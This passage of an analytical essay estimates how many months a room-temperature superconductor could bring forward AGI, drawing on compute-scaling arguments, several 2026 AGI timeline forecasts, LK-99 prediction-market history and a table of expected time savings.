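All these calculations fail if AGI depends on something that more compute can't provide. One reader on Astral Codex Ten called the idea that enough FLOP produces AGI "utterly unproven". Another, who had watched companies build models, wrote that the companies would have no trouble paying for more compute if that alone made a better model. The hard part, this reader said, was solving the problems that appear at each new scale, such as finding ten times as much good data or getting GPUs in different data centres to work together.

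This was in 2023. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, so they evidently expect it to help, but their spending does not prove that more compute is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, who expects AGI early, finds two limitations especially plausible: current systems don't keep learning after training, and they need far more data than people do.

If AGI depends on an idea that can be found without a large computer, better hardware would save no time. If researchers have to test thousands of ideas to find it, cheaper experiments would help. The second case looks more like recent AI research, in which companies spend more on experiments than on their final models. Some of the time would still go to thinking, waiting for data and seeing the results of real-world use, and by Amdahl's law this would limit the overall speedup. If compute accounted for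 only half of the remaining time, a fourfold gain in computing would save roughly half as many years as the table gives.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The most aggressive prominent forecast leaves no time for a new material to reach AI hardware. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. This is narrower than AGI because it covers AI research rather than most cognitive work, but they expect broader abilities to follow.

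Their forecast has changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published within days and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

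Others doubt that it will happen so soon. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely on tidy test problems. He points to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, so his argument does not directly address METR's estimate.

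In its July 2026 list of questions on AGI, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count, a single system has to pass several tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. Because assembling the car requires robotics, this definition is stricter in one respect than one that defines AGI as matching people at cognitive work.

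*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records.

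Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can depend as much on the definition of AGI as on the evidence. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of academics in which the median forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### How much time each product would save

The table assumes, optimistically, that several laboratories confirm a suitable material at the end of 2027. The waits and gains come from the earlier sections, and the gains assume that power limits computing. The factor for cables leaves out everything inside the racks.

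The lower figure in each range is for compute that grows fivefold a year, and the higher one is for budgets that have stopped growing. Algorithms improve threefold a year in both cases. The results are in months (own arithmetic).

| Product, wait and gain | AGI otherwise in 2028 | In 2032 | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cables, 5 years, 1.07× | 0 | 0 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Chip and power wiring, 10 years, 1.3× | 0 | 0 | 1.2–2.1 | 1.2–2.1 |
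| Logic with AI help, 13 years, 4× | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6–11 |
| Logic, 20 years, 4× | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6–11 |
| Logic, 20 years, 10× | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10–18 |
| Logic, 40 years, any gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fivefold growth is unlikely to last until 2050, so the higher figures are more realistic for that column. If progress in algorithms had also stopped, a fourfold gain could save about three and a half years, but there would then be little reason to expect AGI by a particular date. If money were the limit instead of power, the 1.3-fold gain would shrink to between 1.02-fold and 1.07-fold (own calculation from the cost shares).

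Faster deployment would not change the near-term forecasts much. If superconducting cables reached data centres after only three years, they would arrive soon enough to affect a forecast of AGI in 2032, but would bring that date forward by about ten days.

### The chance that the material comes in time

During the LK-99 episode, forecasters asked what would follow if the claim were true, but the surviving questions on two popular sites are about replication and sales, not AGI. Metaculus (2023) asked whether a room-temperature superconductor would be in commercial use by 2025 if someone had replicated one. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, traders gave LK-99 a 21% chance of producing more than $100 million by 2025 if confirmed, in a question listed beside *Conditional on any room-temp superconductor being replicated before 2025*. They seem to have expected a considerable delay even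 if the material was real.

The sites did less well on the physics. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reports that the chance of LK-99 being a real room-temperature superconductor rose above 40% on prediction markets, then fell to 5–10%. Alexander, who made money betting against LK-99, argues that the markets followed media excitement, while the best physicists he knew were sceptical throughout.

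Metaculus forecasters give a median date of September 2052 for the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor, with a range from October 2035 to after 2080, though only 67 people had contributed to that forecast. On a separate question, forecasters put the chance of commercial use before 2030 at 0.6%. On the earlier estimates, a material discovered in 2052 would reach chip wiring between about 2062 and 2072, long after the median dates for AGI from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute.

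The expected saving is the chance of a discovery, multiplied by the chance that AGI comes after the product and by the time saved. If the Metaculus range covers the middle half of the forecasts, as is usual there, the chance of a discovery by October 2035 is about 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply roughly a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050. With wiring that saves 2.1 months, the expected saving is about ten days. With logic that gives a fourfold gain, it would be less than two months, even if engineers were certain to succeed (own arithmetic).

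Discoveries after 2035 would add to the expected saving, but AGI would be more likely to come first. On Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the expected saving is practically zero. AI might find the material sooner than people would, but an AI that could both discover it and get it into factories within a few years would probably be close to AGI already.
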